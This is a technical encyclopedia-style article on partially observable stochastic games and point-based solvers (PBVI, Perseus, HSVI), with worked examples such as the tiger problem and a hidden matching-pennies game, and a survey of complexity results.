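# Heuristic search value iteration and related solvers for partially observable stochastic games

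## Partially observable stochastic games and what it means to solve one

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several players who act over a series of time steps in a situation that changes as they act, while each sees only part of it. Examples include poker, where players can't see each other's cards, and a patrol guarding a site against an intruder whose position it has to guess. The players can also share a goal, as when two robots must work together but have no radio link to share what they see. Researchers in artificial intelligence and game theory use POSGs to study how each player should act, and have built a family of algorithms that compute an answer from a full description of the game.

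Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) is one of the main algorithms in that family and was originally designed for a single player. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best total reward the player can expect, simulates play from the starting point, and tightens both bounds along the simulated path until they nearly meet. Researchers later extended it to cooperating teams and to contests between two opponents where one or neither sees everything. For each extension, they had to replace something that the one-player problem provides, chiefly a compact summary of the past.

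### The model

A POSG has these parts:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a finite set of states, and a probability distribution $b_0$ from which chance draws the first one;
- for each player, a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations;
- a transition function $P(s', z_1,\dots,z_n \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_n)$, the probability that the state moves from $s$ to $s'$ and the players receive observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$ when they choose actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$;
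- for each player $i$, a reward $r_i(s, a_1,\dots,a_n)$;
- a horizon $H$, which is the number of time steps and may be infinite, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that scales down each later reward.

*HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition for two opposing players. *Competition adds complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk) uses a close variant for any number of players.

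At each step, all players choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the combined actions determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Each player then receives its own observation but does not see the state itself. Turn-based games also fit this model, since a player's actions can have no effect when it isn't that player's turn.

A player's history is the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. A strategy gives a probability for each action after each possible history, and the part of a strategy that covers one time step is a decision rule. Once every player has a strategy, only chance remains, and player $i$ can expect the total reward

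$$V_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_{1,t},\dots,a_{n,t})\Big].$$

A POSG with a single player is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a strategy is usually called a policy. A typical example is a robot navigating with a poor sensor. Solving a POMDP means finding a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. This maximum is the value of the problem.

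If there are several players but all receive the same reward, the model is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. The players can agree on a plan beforehand but can't share what they see once play begins. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example in which two rescuers face two doors, and a victim is equally likely to be behind either one. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, then enters one door. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty one, and is penalised if they split up. A planner who saw both signals could score 6 on average. With a penalty of 2, the best plan is for each rescuer to follow their own signal, which yields an average of 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the signals yields −0.4, and the best plan is to ignore them and always enter the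 same agreed door, for an average of 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so whether the team should use them depends on the penalty for splitting up.

### Hidden matching pennies

A zero-sum game is the opposite extreme from a team. It has two players, and one's gain is the other's loss, so a single reward is enough. Player 1 tries to maximize it and player 2 tries to minimize it. The smallest interesting case is a version of matching pennies. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, then player 2 picks, and player 1 receives the following amounts.

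| | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks heads | 2 | −1 |
| Player 1 picks tails | −1 | 1 |

Delage and colleagues model the ordinary version of the game, with payoffs of 1 and −1, as a POSG with three states, and the same construction works here. Play begins in a start state. In the first step only player 1's action matters, and it determines whether the next state is heads or tails. In the second step only player 2's action matters, and the reward comes from the table. Both players always receive the same blank observation, so player 2 learns nothing about the coin. The horizon is 2 and the discount factor is 1.

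Suppose player 1 picks heads with probability $p$. If player 2 picks heads, player 1 expects $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$. If player 2 picks tails, player 1 expects $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$. Player 2 can choose either, so the strategy guarantees player 1 only the smaller number. Since $3p-1$ rises with $p$ and $1-2p$ falls, the guarantee is highest where they cross, at $p=2/5$, and it equals 0.2 there. Because the table is symmetric, the same calculation shows that player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.2 by picking heads with probability 2/5, whatever player 1 does.

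Player 1 favours tails even though heads carries the bigger prize. Player 2 loses more from a match on heads, so a modest chance of player 1 choosing heads is enough to stop player 2 from picking heads every time.

Player 1 can guarantee 0.2 and player 2 can prevent anything more, so 0.2 is the value of this game. The pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Every finite-horizon zero-sum POSG has such a value. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, derive this from the minimax theorem, by which the highest total player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest total player 2 can hold it to. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so it makes sense to solve the game for one player at a time by looking for the strategy with the best worst case.

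The exploitability of a strategy measures how far its worst case falls short of the value. For player 1,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1)=v^*-\min_{\pi_2}V(\pi_1,\pi_2),$$

and for player 2 it is the most that player 1 can get, minus $v^*$. Suppose player 1 always picks heads. Player 2 replies with tails, player 1 gets −1, and the exploitability is $0.2-(-1)=1.2$. Always picking tails comes out the same. For player 2 the two fixed choices differ: always heads concedes 2 and has exploitability 1.8, while always tails concedes 1 and has exploitability 0.8. A fair coin toss does much better for player 1, with a worst case of 0 and so an exploitability of 0.2. A strategy with exploitability of at most ε is ε-optimal.

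Outside zero-sum games, finding an equilibrium guarantees less. If player 2 receives the same reward as player 1, the pennies game becomes a Dec-POMDP whose best plan is for both to pick heads and collect 2. Both picking tails is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone turns a reward of 1 into −1. Garrido-Merchán proves that a best joint policy is always an equilibrium and that a bad equilibrium can fall arbitrarily far below the best. Researchers who work on teams therefore look for optimal joint policies. When the players' rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum, different equilibria can give the players different rewards, and there may be no single value for an algorithm to converge to.

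### Why one player can use a belief and two cannot

Histories pile up quickly, but a lone player doesn't need to remember its history in full. It can keep a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $z$, the player updates belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(s',z\mid s,a)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_s b(s)\,P(s'',z\mid s,a)}.$$

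Two histories that lead to the same belief leave the player in the same position, since nothing else about the past affects what can happen next. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) describes how this turns a POMDP into a fully observable problem in which the belief is the state. The best achievable total is then a function of the belief, called the value function, and one-player solvers work on that function.

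Suppose a machine places the coin in matching pennies, choosing heads with probability 0.4, and player 2 gets a glimpse of it that is correct 80% of the time. Player 2 then faces a small POMDP. After the update, player 2's belief in heads is $0.32/(0.32+0.12)\approx0.73$ if the glimpse showed heads and $0.08/(0.08+0.48)\approx0.14$ if it showed tails. Player 2 wins on a mismatch, so the optimal policy is to pick tails in the first case and heads in the second.

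Now suppose player 1 places the coin again. The machine's 0.4 probability of heads was public, but player 1's probability of heads is part of a strategy that player 2 never sees. If player 1 picks heads 90% of the time, the same glimpse of tails should leave player 2 with a belief of 0.69 in heads rather than 0.14. This difficulty arises even without conflict. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cooperative matching pennies game, where the second player's best choice is worth $\max(p,1-p)$. Nobody can compute that value without knowing $p$, the first player's probability of heads. The paper uses the term "backward dependence problem" for cases like this, where the value of a late decision depends on how the players were choosing earlier. Chess doesn't have this problem because the board shows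 everything that matters.

Player 1 therefore needs beliefs about player 2's beliefs. Suppose player 1 has placed heads and wants to predict player 2's reply. The reply depends on the glimpse, so player 1 should think it 80% likely that player 2's belief in heads is 0.73 and 20% likely that it is 0.14. Even that assumes player 2 thinks player 1 places heads with probability 0.4. If the game continued, player 1's next move would depend on its belief about player 2's belief, player 2's next move would depend on its belief about that belief, and so on. Horák and colleagues call this the problem of nested beliefs, and Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no finite summary of one player's history can replace the whole hierarchy of beliefs.

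Horák and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting themselves to one-sided games, in which player 2 sees everything. Player 2 can then compute player 1's belief exactly, and player 1 doesn't have to guess at any hidden belief of player 2's. Other researchers move the reasoning to a planner outside the game, who knows both players' strategies and can compute the joint distribution over hidden states and histories, called the occupancy state. The players never observe this distribution, so a method that solves the second step of matching pennies on its own, taking player 1's probability of 2/5 as fixed, may return "always heads" for player 2, which is harmless against 2/5 but badly exploitable otherwise.

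### Kinds of guarantee

Researchers use "solve" for results of quite different strength. At the strong end, an exact method computes an equilibrium, up to rounding error. A linear program over the written-out game does this for two-player zero-sum games.

HSVI belongs to a slightly weaker class, which is often just as good in practice. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the algorithm is guaranteed to stop after finitely many steps with an ε-optimal answer. Delage and colleagues prove this for finite-horizon zero-sum POSGs, and Horák and colleagues for one-sided games with discounting. The lower and upper bounds are also valid throughout the run. If a run on the pennies game were interrupted with a lower bound of 0.15 and an upper bound of 0.22 at the starting point, the value would lie between them, however crude the search had been. Bounds on the value don't automatically supply a strategy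 that achieves it, so Horák and colleagues need a separate procedure to extract one.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind several strong poker programs, adjusts both players' strategies over many iterations. Its error shrinks towards zero but it converges only in the limit, so the user must decide when to stop. The user can measure the exploitability of a strategy by fixing it and solving the POMDP that the opponent then faces.

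Point-based methods compute values only at a finite sample of beliefs or occupancy states and infer the rest, so their error depends on how densely the sample covers the points that matter. Bounding this error requires the value function to change little between neighbouring points. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) proves a property of this kind, uniform continuity, for zero-sum POSGs. Point-based methods scale poorly with the number of dimensions, because halving the spacing of a grid in $d$ dimensions takes about $2^d$ times as many points, and an occupancy state has one dimension for every combination of a hidden state and the players' histories.

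Some methods come with no guarantees, including RTDP-Bel, a POMDP solver that rounds beliefs to a grid and stores their values in a table. Horák and colleagues explain that these values can oscillate forever and need not be upper or lower bounds on the true value. RTDP-Bel has still performed well in practice, but a user cannot tell from the output alone whether a particular run went wrong.

### How hard the problems are

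Complexity theorists turn a planning problem into a yes-or-no question by asking whether some policy reaches a given threshold in a given model. For finite-horizon POMDPs, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this question is PSPACE-complete. A computer can answer it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but no known algorithm does so in polynomial time, and most specialists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories and policies, as a count by Garrido-Merchán shows. With two actions and two observations, a player has over a million possible histories of length ten, and the number of deterministic ten-step policies has more than 105,000 digits.

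*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that the threshold question is undecidable over an infinite horizon, with or without discounting, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every infinite-horizon POMDP. Solvers can still approximate the value when rewards are discounted. With $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards between −1 and 1, everything after the first 149 steps changes the total by less than 0.01, so planning for 149 steps determines the value to within that margin. This doesn't settle the threshold question, because the value may lie too close to the threshold for any margin to decide. Without discounting, even approximation is undecidable, as Garrido-Merchán records.

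None of this depends on nested beliefs, as hidden stochastic games show. In these games two opponents see each other's actions and receive the same signal, so they share one belief. Ziliotto nevertheless constructed one in which the long-run average payoff has no value that both players can guarantee. In *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026) found a subclass in which the value does exist. Roughly, the shared belief in this subclass keeps returning close to one fixed belief, however the players act. An algorithm can approximate the value of these games, but Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute it exactly.

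A second player who shares the reward but not the observations makes even short problems much harder. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that Dec-POMDPs with two or more players are NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. It is therefore proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them, while for POMDPs this is only suspected. Under a standard assumption, the worst case takes more than exponential time.

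Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of a few types can cover a huge square board so that all neighbours match. The board is exponentially larger than its description, which gives only the side length in binary. In the game, each player sees the position of one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it, and the team is penalised if the answers clash. Neither player knows which square the other was given, so the team can be sure of avoiding penalties only if both players answer according to the same correct tiling of the entire board. Finding a joint policy that is never penalised therefore amounts to solving the puzzle.

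Goldsmith and Mundhenk added opponents. They ask whether one team has policies that earn each of its members a positive total whatever the other team does, over a number of steps equal to the size of the model. For two teams of two or more, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP. Roughly, an algorithm for it may guess the first team's exponentially large policies and then call a powerful subroutine to look for a counter-strategy. Allen's *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* proves the same classification under a different notion of rational competition. Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider only deterministic policies. In hidden matching pennies, no deterministic policy guarantees player 1 a positive total, because either fixed choice can leave player 1 with −1. Player 1 can secure 0.2 by randomising. Their theorem is therefore about the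 difficulty of finding an unbeatable fixed plan, which is a different task from computing an equilibrium.

The problem is easier for two single players with opposed rewards. One can write a finite-horizon POSG as a game tree, with a branch for every move and chance event. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can be computed in time polynomial in the size of its tree, provided that neither player forgets what it has seen and done. Garrido-Merchán adds that without this condition the problem becomes NP-hard, which helps explain why games with teams are harder to solve than games between two single opponents. A team whose members can't communicate behaves like one player who keeps forgetting some of what it has observed.

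The game tree grows exponentially with the horizon, so a method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree still takes time exponential in the horizon. If two players each have two actions and two observations, there are 16 combinations per step, and a ten-step game has up to $16^{10}$ joint histories, about 1.1 trillion.

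## Point-based value iteration for a single agent

A single agent can plan over beliefs instead of histories. A plan that works well at one belief usually works well at nearby ones, so point-based solvers plan at only a sample of beliefs.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain POMDPs in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* with a small example that has since become standard. A player faces two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either one, and a reward is behind the other. At each step the player either opens a door or listens. Opening the door with the reward gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After the player opens either door, the tiger moves behind a random door and play continues. Listening gives −1, and the player hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The discount factor here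 is 0.95.

Let $b$ be the player's probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5, and one growl from the left raises it to 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}=\frac{0.7225}{0.745}\approx 0.97.$$

A growl from the left and a growl from the right cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The right door now looks safer, and opening it has an expected immediate reward of $10b-100(1-b)$.

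| Growls from the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

A player who opened a door after one growl would pick the correct one 85% of the time and still lose 6.5 on average. A third matching growl would make the player more certain than two, but it costs another 1, delays all later rewards and comes only 83% of the time. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best plan is to listen until one side has two more growls than the other, then open the door on the other side. With a discount factor of 0.95, this plan is worth about 19.4 from the start. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the player would have to wait for five more growls on one side than the other.

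### Why the value function is a maximum of α-vectors

With one step left, the player has three possible plans. Opening the right door pays 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right, which we can write as the pair (10, −100). Opening the left door gives (−100, 10) and listening gives (−1, −1). Each pair is an α-vector. A player with belief $b$ expects the average of the two numbers, weighted by the belief, so the value of a fixed plan is a straight line in $b$. The player can choose whichever plan is best at its current belief, so the value function is the highest of these lines:

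$$V(b)=\max_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\sum_s \alpha(s)\,b(s),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of α-vectors. With one step left, listening is best for beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9, and opening a door is best outside that range.

A longer plan, with many steps and branches, also has one expected total for each hidden state, and the player's belief only determines how to average those totals. The highest of several straight lines is convex, so the value function sags between the ends, where the player is nearly certain of the state. Over an infinite horizon, representing the value function exactly may take infinitely many vectors, but a long enough finite horizon approximates it as closely as the user likes.

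### Why exact value iteration explodes

Exact value iteration builds the vectors for $t$ steps from the vectors for $t-1$ steps. A longer plan consists of a first action and, for each observation that can follow, one of the old plans to continue with. If there are $n$ old vectors, $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations, one round can therefore produce

$$|A|\cdot n^{|O|}$$

new vectors. In the tiger problem this takes 3 vectors to $3\cdot 3^2=27$, then to 2,187, then to more than 14 million for plans of only four steps.

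Most of these plans are useless, such as listening and then opening the left door whatever the growl. Only five of the 27 two-step plans are best at even one belief, and a solver can delete the others before the next round. But to check whether a vector is useless, the solver may have to solve a linear program with a variable for every state and a constraint for every competing vector. It also has to generate the vectors before it can delete them.

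In *Point-based value iteration*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003) attribute the difficulty of solving POMDPs to the number of hidden states (the "curse of dimensionality") and the number of possible histories (the "curse of history"). They argue that the curse of history is usually the bigger obstacle. In their test problem, Tag, a robot chases a moving opponent that it can see only when both are in the same cell. Tag has 870 states, 5 actions and 30 observations, so one round of exact value iteration could produce more than $10^{20}$ vectors before pruning.

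### A point-based backup, step by step

A point-based backup computes only the new vector that is best at a chosen belief. Suppose the tiger player has two steps left and a belief of 0.85, and the solver already has the three one-step vectors. The backup goes as follows.

1. **Project the old vectors back one step.** For each action $a$ and observation $z$, the solver turns each old vector $\alpha$ into $g(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s',z\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')$. The tiger stays put while the player listens, so this only multiplies each entry by 0.95 and by the probability of the growl. For a growl from the left, the vector (10, −100) becomes $(0.95\cdot0.85\cdot10,\ 0.95\cdot0.15\cdot(-100))=(8.075,\,-14.25)$.
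2. **Choose the best continuation for each observation.** At $b=0.85$, the projected vectors for a growl from the left are worth 4.73 for opening the right door, −0.71 for listening and −68.42 for opening the left door. After a growl from the right, listening is worth −0.24 and either door −10.90. The solver therefore chooses "open right" after a left growl and "listen" after a right one.
3. **Add the immediate reward.** For listening, the total is $(-1,-1)+(8.075,-14.25)+(-0.1425,-0.8075)\approx(6.93,\,-16.06)$, which is worth 3.48 at $b=0.85$.
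4. **Compare the actions.** The same calculation gives −7.45 for opening the right door now and −84.45 for the left. The solver keeps the listening vector.

Step 2 reduces the computation because, at a single belief, the solver can make the choice for each observation separately. The work therefore grows with $n\cdot|O|$ instead of the $n^{|O|}$ of an exact backup, which combines every choice for one observation with every choice for the others.

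The new vector represents a complete plan, so it also gives a value at beliefs the solver never visited. For example, the plan is worth 6.2 at a belief of 0.97 and −4.6 at a belief of 0.5, where listening twice does better at −1.95. Older grid methods stored only a number at each belief and had to interpolate between beliefs.

### The PBVI algorithm

Pineau and colleagues built point-based value iteration (PBVI) around this backup. The algorithm also chooses which beliefs to use. It starts with a set $B$ containing only the starting belief, then alternates between two phases.

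In the first phase, point-based value iteration backs up every belief in $B$ over many rounds. It keeps at most one vector per belief, so the number of vectors never exceeds $|B|$. Over an infinite horizon, the number of rounds $T$ must satisfy $\gamma^T(R_{\max}-R_{\min})<\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest immediate rewards. For the tiger problem with $\varepsilon=1$, this takes 92 rounds.

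In the second phase, PBVI expands $B$. From each belief in the set, it simulates one step of every action and adds the resulting belief that is farthest from everything already in $B$, so the set at most doubles each time. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the tiger problem, opening a door leads back to 0.5, which is already in $B$, so the first expansion always adds 0.85 or 0.15. Later expansions add 0.97, 0.995 and so on. PBVI never backs up a belief such as 0.6, which no sequence of growls can produce.

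The user can stop after any expansion and use the current vectors, which makes PBVI an "anytime" algorithm. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, recommend starting with a vector that has $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in every entry, which is −2,000 for the tiger problem. No policy can do worse than that, and leaving out a vector cannot raise the maximum, so with this starting vector the computed value is always a lower bound on the true value.

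That longer paper also improves the expansion phase with a rule that estimates how large an error each candidate belief could cause and weights it by the probability of reaching that belief. With this rule and 256 beliefs, PBVI caught the opponent in every run of Tag and scored −6.75. Using more than 4,000 beliefs drawn at random from the whole space instead brought no improvement. QMDP, a baseline that needs little computation and plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, scored −16.62 and caught the opponent in 19% of runs.

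A nursing-home simulation shows why QMDP falls short. A robot with a 676-state model has to find a patient on a map with a corridor and a side room. The QMDP robot reached the entrance to the room, where the patient was equally likely to be in any of three directions, and stayed there. The PBVI robot searched the room, concluded that the patient was not in it, and moved down the corridor until it found the patient.

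### The error bound

Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled one. Pineau and colleagues prove that after any number of rounds $t$, the PBVI value $V^B_t$ differs from the exact $t$-step value $V^*_t$ by at most

$$\max_b\big|V^B_t(b)-V^*_t(b)\big|\;\le\;\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof first bounds the error from a single backup. Let $b'$ be the belief where PBVI loses the most by lacking the best vector $\alpha'$, and let $\alpha$ be the best vector at the nearest sampled belief $b$. Since $\alpha$ is at least as good as $\alpha'$ at $b$, the advantage of $\alpha'$ at $b'$ is at most $(\alpha'-\alpha)\cdot(b'-b)$. This is at most $\delta$ times the largest difference between corresponding entries of the two vectors. Any total discounted reward lies between $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the error from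 one backup is at most $\delta(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. Each further round adds a new error of at most this size and shrinks the old ones by a factor of $\gamma$, so the errors sum to at most this bound times $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, which gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

In the tiger problem with $\delta=0.01$, the bound on one backup is $110\cdot0.01/0.05=22$, and the bound on the whole run is

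$$\frac{110\cdot 0.01}{0.05^2}=440.$$

The value at the start is only 19.4, so this bound is of almost no use. Reducing the bound to 1 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.00002, which takes 44,000 evenly spaced beliefs for a problem with two states.

Much of the looseness in the bound comes from allowing two vectors to differ by as much as 2,200, the difference between finding the reward at every step forever and finding the tiger at every step forever. The values of near-optimal plans differ by only about 110 in any state, because opening the wrong door yields 110 less than opening the right one and the problem then restarts. Using 110 instead of 2,200 reduces the bound from 440 to 22.

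The bound is also loose because $\delta$ is measured over all beliefs. Pineau and colleagues note that the bound still holds if $\delta$ covers only the beliefs that the player can reach. In the tiger problem, these are the beliefs for a lead of 0, 1, 2 or more growls on either side, and the fifteen beliefs for leads of up to seven are enough to push the bound below 0.5. Few problems are this favorable. In Tag, the estimated bound became tighter than the trivial one, $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, only once there were more sampled beliefs than states. Pineau and colleagues call the bound "quite loose" but still find it useful for deciding which belief to add next.

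The bound applies to the computed value, but actual play can temporarily get worse as the set grows. On one of the team's maze problems, the average reward fell after an expansion and then recovered.

### Perseus

PBVI backs up every belief in its set in every round. *Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) avoids much of this work. It first collects a large, fixed set of beliefs, often 10,000, by acting at random. In each round it backs up a random belief from the set, crosses off every belief whose value is now at least as high as before, and repeats with the remaining beliefs until none are left. If a backup would lower the value at the chosen belief, Perseus reuses the old vector there.

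Suppose Perseus starts the tiger problem with a value of −2,000 in both states and first picks the belief that gives each state probability 0.5. The backup yields the vector for listening, with −1,901 in both entries. This vector raises the value at every belief, so the round ends after one backup, however large the belief set is.

On Tag, Perseus scored −6.85 with 10,000 beliefs and 205 vectors, close to PBVI's −6.75 with 256 beliefs and 203 vectors. Pineau and colleagues also ran both algorithms on the nursing-home problem. Both algorithms found equally good policies in similar time, but PBVI had a much better one after 100 seconds and used less memory. Spaan and Vlassis see the large belief set as an advantage, since random beliefs take little computation to collect and a large set covers the reachable beliefs more densely.

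### Point-based solvers in 2025 and 2026

*Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) reports that most state-of-the-art offline solvers, which compute a whole policy before play begins, still use point-based backups. Among them are HSVI and SARSOP, which also maintain an upper bound on the value. According to *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025), SARSOP is usually considered the best ε-optimal offline solver, and researchers often use it to calibrate other methods on small and medium-sized problems. Researchers still use plain PBVI too, and *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) applies it to computer models that run alongside physical systems. It initializes PBVI with the value of the fully observable problem, which speeds up convergence, but that value is too optimistic to guarantee a lower bound. PBVI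 stops once the best action at every sampled belief has stayed the same for a set number of rounds. Escudie and colleagues have adapted PBVI to two-player zero-sum games.

The main limit is now the number of states. Each α-vector has one entry per state, and a backup has to consult the model at every state. *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (2025) calls this impractical for large problems with models that are slow to compute, and You et al. report that even SARSOP struggles with millions of states. They replace each vector with a neural network that takes a state and returns its value. The solver trains the network on a sample of states, so it never has to list them all. This let them solve a RockSample benchmark problem with over 400 million states, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. A trained network only approximates its vector,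 so its values are not guaranteed lower bounds.

Online planners choose each action during play, usually by simulating possible futures, instead of computing a full policy. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) presents one that runs tens of thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. On large problems, it was at least 20 times as efficient as the previous best parallel planner. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, note that simulation-based planners typically provide no upper bound on the optimal value. Without one, a user planning a medical treatment or a flight path can estimate how well a policy will do but not how much better another might be.

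## Heuristic search value iteration for a single agent

PBVI and Perseus keep only a lower bound on the value. HSVI, which Smith and Simmons introduced in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2004), also keeps an upper bound. It uses the gap between the two bounds to choose which beliefs to back up and stops when the gap at the starting belief is at most ε.

### The two bounds

Like PBVI, HSVI represents the lower bound by a set of α-vectors, and each point-based backup adds one vector to the set. To get the first vector, HSVI computes, for each action, the discounted total of receiving that action's worst reward at every step. It then sets every entry of the vector to the largest of these totals. In the tiger problem with discount factor 0.95, listening gives a reward of −1 and opening the wrong door gives −100, so the largest total comes from always listening. This total is $-1/(1-0.95)=-20$,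 so the first vector is (−20, −20).

Vectors would not work for the upper bound, because adding a vector to a maximum can only raise it. HSVI stores points instead. Each point is a belief $b_i$ paired with a number $v_i$ that is at least the optimal value there. The value function is convex, so between any two beliefs it lies on or below the straight line that joins its values. If a belief $b$ is a mixture of stored beliefs, the same mixture of their numbers is therefore an upper bound at $b$, and HSVI takes the lowest such mixture:

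$$\bar V(b)=\min\Big\{\sum_i\lambda_i v_i \;:\; \sum_i\lambda_i b_i=b,\ \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}.$$

This is a linear program. The first points are the corners of the belief space, where all probability is on one state. Their values come from solving the easier problem in which the player always sees the state. A player who could see the tiger would collect 10 at every step, for a total of 200, so the upper bound starts at 200 everywhere. The true value at the initial belief is about 19.4.

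A backup at $b$ improves both bounds. It adds a vector to the lower bound and the following point to the upper bound, where $b^{a,z}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $z$:

$$\Big(b,\ \max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_z P(z\mid b,a)\,\bar V(b^{a,z})\Big]\Big).$$

Each backup needs $\bar V$ at every belief that can follow, which means solving many linear programs. Smith and Simmons (2005), in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, replaced them in a second version, HSVI2, with the sawtooth rule, a cheaper interpolation that Hauskrecht had proposed. It considers one stored point at a time together with the corners. Let $V_c(b)=\sum_s b(s)v_s$ be the average of the corner values, and let $c_i=\min_{s:\,b_i(s)>0} b(s)/b_i(s)$ be the largest share of $b$ that $b_i$ can make up. Then

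$$\bar V_{\text{saw}}(b)=V_c(b)+\min_i\, c_i\,\big(v_i-V_c(b_i)\big),$$

with the minimum over the stored points that are not corners.

Suppose the tiger solver has stored upper bounds of 176.8 at belief 0.5 and 178.1 at belief 0.85, with 200 at the corners. At belief 0.6, the linear program mixes the two stored points and gets 177.1. The sawtooth rule can use only one of them, so its best mixture is 80% of the point at 0.5 and 20% of a corner, which gives 181.4. This bound is looser but still valid, and the rule takes time proportional to the number of states for each stored point. On the Tag problem, the sawtooth rule made upper-bound updates about 100 times faster.

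### A trial, step by step

Each trial follows a single path of beliefs from the starting belief. At a belief $b$ reached after $t$ steps, HSVI does the following.

1. It ends the path if the gap is at most $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$.
2. It picks the action $a^*$ with the highest upper bound.
3. It picks the observation with the largest value of $P(z\mid b,a^*)\cdot\text{excess}(b^{a^*,z},t+1)$, where the excess gap is $\text{excess}(b,t)=\bar V(b)-\underline V(b)-\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$ and $\underline V$ is the lower bound.
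4. It moves to the resulting belief and repeats.

When the path ends, HSVI backs up the beliefs on it in reverse order, so that each backup can use the improvements made further along.

The tolerance in step 1 grows with depth because discounting reduces the effect of later errors. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, a gap of 2 is acceptable after 14 steps.

Step 2 picks the highest upper bound because that is the action that determines the upper bound after a backup. The new lower bound is at least as high as the lower bound for $a^*$, so the new gap satisfies

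$$\text{gap}(b)\le\gamma\sum_z P(z\mid b,a^*)\,\text{gap}(b^{a^*,z}).$$

If $a^*$ is a bad action, repeated backups lower its upper bound until another action has a higher one. A search that followed the highest lower bound could keep choosing a mediocre action forever, since more work on that action would only raise its lower bound.

Subtracting $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$ from both sides of the inequality gives the same relation for excess gaps:

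$$\text{excess}(b,t)\le\gamma\sum_z P(z\mid b,a^*)\,\text{excess}(b^{a^*,z},t+1).$$

Step 3 picks the observation that contributes most to this sum. Earlier methods usually sampled observations at random or weighted the plain gap, but Smith and Simmons found that the excess gap worked better.

In the tiger problem with $\varepsilon=1$, the upper bound at the start is $-1+0.95\cdot200=189$ for listening and $-45+190=145$ for opening a door, so the first trial listens. Both growls are equally likely and lead to equal gaps. If HSVI breaks the tie in favour of the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. Listening still has the higher upper bound, 189 against 183.5, and another growl from the left has probability 0.745, so the trial moves to a belief of 0.97. There, opening the right door has the higher upper bound, 196.7 against 189, and the belief returns to 0.5.

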